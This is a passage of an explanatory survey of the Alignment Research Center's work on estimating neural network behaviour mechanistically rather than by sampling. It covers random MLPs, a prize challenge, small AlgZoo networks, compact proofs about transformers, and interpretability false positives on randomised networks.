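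The same approach estimates how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. ARC describes such problems as expectations of random products and calls its methods relatively general, but these methods don't yet cover half-spaces adjusted by training.

### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the main result so far. A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or 0 if it is negative. In the paper, every layer has n neurons, the weights are random, and the inputs are independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The paper's algorithm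 takes one particular set of weights and estimates the average of each output over these random inputs.

The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate without running it. If a neuron has two independent standard normal inputs, with weights 3 and 4, their weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The positive part of this sum averages 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

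Later layers are harder because neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are correlated. The outputs are also no longer normally distributed, since they are never negative. The algorithm keeps track of this with statistics called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from the normal one, for which they are all zero. For two quantities X and Y,

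average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

so setting the covariance to zero amounts to presuming independence. The algorithm makes a milder presumption, dropping only the cumulants above some order K. It works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the terms.
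3. At each layer of neurons, approximate the rule "keep it if positive" by a series of polynomials, and use the series to estimate the cumulants of the outputs up to order K.
4. After the last layer, read off the means.

This version fails without corrections. The covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the network's width n grows, but the variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink. Cutting the series short therefore causes little error in the covariances, but an error in the variances that persists in wider networks. To correct this, Wu and colleagues separately calculate cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, and for odd K they also keep one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both corrections, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

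With the corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. To reach an error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the fastest version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The faster time holds only when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose neurons apply a polynomial.

The experiments used the ordinary positive-part rule, widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. At width 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the depth L roughly as (L/n)ᴷ. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper, or in narrow networks when the required error is very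 small. They counted arithmetic operations rather than seconds, and in their current code, minor operations that barely affect the count take up most of the running time.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that each output was 1 if a total exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computing power as 5,695 sampled runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. That many samples would almost certainly include no such event. ARC wants this kind of estimate for catastrophes, although the event here was only a large random sum.

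In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) treats this result as part of the base case of ARC's argument by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Even the base case is incomplete, because the method breaks down in deep networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition site AIcrowd therefore offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimates. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

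The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide and eight layers deep. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Variations of sampling had tended to do best by the time that phase closed in August, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

These entries did more than run the network on random inputs and average the results. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes several built on a Kerdock design, a set of about 66,000 input directions spread very evenly. One contestant proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no other fixed set of that size with positive weights could reduce the error by more than about 0.02 per cent. Contestants also ran small pilot samples to find neurons that rarely or never fired, and left them out of the main run.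 Team Puffi combined the evenly spread inputs with a mechanistic estimate of the first nine layers, which cut the final error by a further 17.6 per cent.

The same team's purely mechanistic entry was the best advance on ARC's method. It estimates the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns instead of storing them all. On 30 test networks, its error was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's method with K = 3 and 48 per cent lower than with K = 4, and it used roughly 1/200 of the compute that K = 4 requires. Its error was still nearly eight times the error from the Kerdock inputs.

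For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to help methods based on cumulants. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so if the conjectured formula is right, the error at K = 3 should fall by a factor of about 500. A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would confirm that they work in wide networks, but it would not change the result at 32 layers. Submissions closed on 17 October and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, but by early December the organisers did not appear to have published the final results.

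Phase 1 lasted about two months, so its results are weak evidence about the best possible algorithm. They matter more for ARC's plan, which adapts a method for random networks to each step of training and therefore needs that method to work at realistic depths.

### The first trained weights

ARC has also studied a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights. Dropping the higher cumulants no longer works, because training can make them the largest. ARC instead let π be a description of the network as a polynomial in its inputs, and believes an algorithm could learn this description alongside training. Turning the description into an estimate requires summing an infinite series. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method for the other cases.

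This is a small example of what the findability claim requires, since training produces the structure and the explanation is built up at the same time. But the network has only two layers, and the first stays random.

### AlgZoo

Small networks with every weight trained are harder to explain, even when they have very few parameters. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform simple tasks on lists. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number. These are *recurrent* networks, which read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step.

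The network with ten parameters takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to find the smaller. It has two hidden neurons. In a perfect version that ARC built by hand, these neurons hold the positive parts of x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2 and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position.

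The trained network is slightly less tidy. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, any difference between a₀ and a₁ favors the correct answer. In the other two they need to be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network should therefore err only when x₀ and x₁ are extremely close, on about one pair in 13,000, very near the measured rate. Once ARC understood the network, this estimate took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

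ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise left in its explanation is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the parameters. For this network, ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where an inequality helps, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly used about that many bits.

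The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. An explanation that went through every region would have been too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network. ARC also used what it learned to build a version that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

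### The 432-parameter network

The network that ARC has not managed to explain takes a list of ten numbers as input, has 16 hidden neurons and gives the right answer 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions instead of analysing each region.

Two of the neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. The first computes how much the latest number exceeds the previous maximum, or 0 if it doesn't. The second holds the previous maximum, which it updates by adding the last increase. If the list begins 4, 9, 7, the first neuron's values are 4, 5 and 0, and the second's are 0, 4 and 9.

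Three more neurons use these two to compute, at least approximately, the maximum of the list with one particular number left out. These maxima help find the second-largest number. In the list 4, 9, 7, the maximum is still 9 if the 4 or the 7 is left out, but it drops to 7 if the 9 is left out. ARC built a network with 22 hidden neurons that calculates all ten of these maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

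But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it can't be doing exactly the same thing. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC couldn't match to any part of its own design. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and it can't explain how the errors add up. ARC can describe a good way to solve the task and part of what the network does, but it can't use this to calculate the network's accuracy, which is 95.3 per cent.

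Sampling is hard to match here because it gives a precise estimate with little computing. A thousand runs, at roughly 3,000 multiplications each, take about three million multiplications and give the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged others to do as well mechanistically with the same amount of computing, on average over slightly altered copies of the network so that nobody can win with a lucky guess. ARC would regard success as a major breakthrough. Its own success with random MLPs may not help much. It expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because using the same weights repeatedly makes complicated structure more likely to arise.

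In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". One reader replied that he had already done it. An AI-written summary of his method gives the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure, and attributes all the network's errors to numbers of neighbouring rank that are too close together. The repository is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The exact agreement is also a reason for caution, because two independent calculations would agree to six decimal places only if the sample contained something like 100 billion lists, but they would agree automatically if both used the same lists. The summary doesn't compare how much computation the method and sampling need, which is the comparison the challenge is about.

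### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought certainty about a model's performance rather than a good estimate. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has about 8,300 parameters, and on average they are right 99.92 per cent of the time.

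The mechanism is easy to describe. The network looks at all four numbers, gives more attention to larger ones, and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 42 gets about twelve times as much as 40. Gross and colleagues used this understanding to write computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. These results are averages over the 151 networks:

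| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all 64⁴ (16.8 million) lists | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Reduces every list to lists with at most three different numbers | about 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the way attention grows with size | about 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case sums | about 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

Understanding the network a little reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of four million, and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowered the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points.

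A proof loses accuracy because it has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't calculate. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. A proof that handles each part separately has to combine the worst case of one, 0, with the worst case of the other, −10, although both can't happen together. The last two rows of the table differ because of a trick that avoids some of these impossible combinations by moving the part that depends on y into the same calculation.

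Small errors are the bigger obstacle. The table of attention scores has one main pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the table with that pattern changes little. But calculating the full table takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues instead simplified the matrices that produce it and assumed that the leftover errors combined as badly as possible. Their bound on the error was then orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that often no short reason exists why such errors don't build up.

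A heuristic argument doesn't need a worst-case bound on the errors. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1 can add up to 100, but they typically add up to about 10, which is the estimate we get by presuming independence. Gross and colleagues suggest this kind of estimate as a way forward. The difficulty of compact proofs is therefore a reason to prefer ARC's goal to formal guarantees, and only weak evidence that the goal can't be reached.

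The computing power needed to prove the 95.3 per cent guarantee could instead run the network on roughly a thousand randomly sampled lists. That sample would give the network's accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, though without certainty.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Many methods in the field produce a convincing account of a network without testing whether one could predict the network's performance from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that this can go badly wrong. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

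The paper repeats the experiment with BERT, a language model from Google, after setting all its weights at random. This version had learned nothing, but a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity, could still classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative to some extent. A random network's activity still contains information about the words, so the probe can learn the task itself. Its success shows what information is present in the network, but not what the network does with it.

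Other common methods have similar problems. Maps of which parts of an image influenced a decision can look just as sensible after someone randomises the network's weights. *Sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's activity into separate features, find apparently meaningful features even in transformers with random weights. Searches for the circuit responsible for a behaviour can also succeed on random networks, and can find several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

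The paper recommends running every method on a randomised copy of the network and trusting only results that are clearly stronger on the original. This removes some false discoveries but doesn't settle which of several incompatible explanations is right. More data doesn't always settle it either, because a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own.

ARC's standard protects better against this mistake, because an explanation counts only if it leads to an accurate number. For a random network, ARC's estimator gets the average output approximately right without an explanation. A trained network needs an explanation where its behaviour departs from that kind of estimate. Competing explanations are still a problem if they match on average performance but differ on the rare situations that ARC cares about most.

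### The cost of training and the cost of explaining

The findability claim concerns the compute needed to explain a network divided by the compute needed to train it. ARC hopes to keep this ratio near 1 as networks grow, but hardly any of the work so far measures it.

Wu and colleagues came closest to measuring how efficiently explanations can be found. They trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, first in the ordinary way, on sampled inputs, and then by using mechanistic estimates of its error, with about the same computing power per step. The mechanistic version worked but was slightly less efficient, so for this tiny network, following the training mechanistically took only a little more computation than the training itself. But the estimator treated the weights as random throughout and never had to identify what the network had learned, which may be why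 the mechanistic version was less efficient.

For the AlgZoo networks, only the training side of the ratio is easy to estimate. Suppose ARC trained the 432-parameter network on a billion lists, a generous guess. Training takes about three times as many operations as running the network, so this would take some 2 × 10¹³ operations, which a single graphics card can do in minutes. Several researchers have put substantial effort into explaining the network and have not finished. Measured by human effort, the ratio is already enormous, but Christiano's bet is about two automatic searches, and ARC has no automatic search that can explain these networks. Others have automated a little of the work. Gross and colleagues mention a method by Michaud and others that turns recurrent networks with two-dimensional hidden states into programs.

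Explanations may take less effort to find when one mechanism applies to many networks, as it did for the transformers that find the largest number. Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by studying a single network, and it held for all 151, so the human effort per network was less than 1 per cent of what separate studies would have required. They then tested the approach on 604 more networks that handled lists of different lengths. However, all these networks had the same design and learned nearly the same task, and the operations in the table are those needed to run the proofs, not to discover the mechanism.

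The claim is about how the ratio between the compute needed to explain a network and the compute needed to train it changes with the network's size, so a single ratio would not settle it. ARC has roughly explained networks of 10 and 32 parameters by hand and has partly explained one with 432. To test the claim, it would need one automatic method that works on networks of several sizes, and a record of the compute used to train and explain each one.
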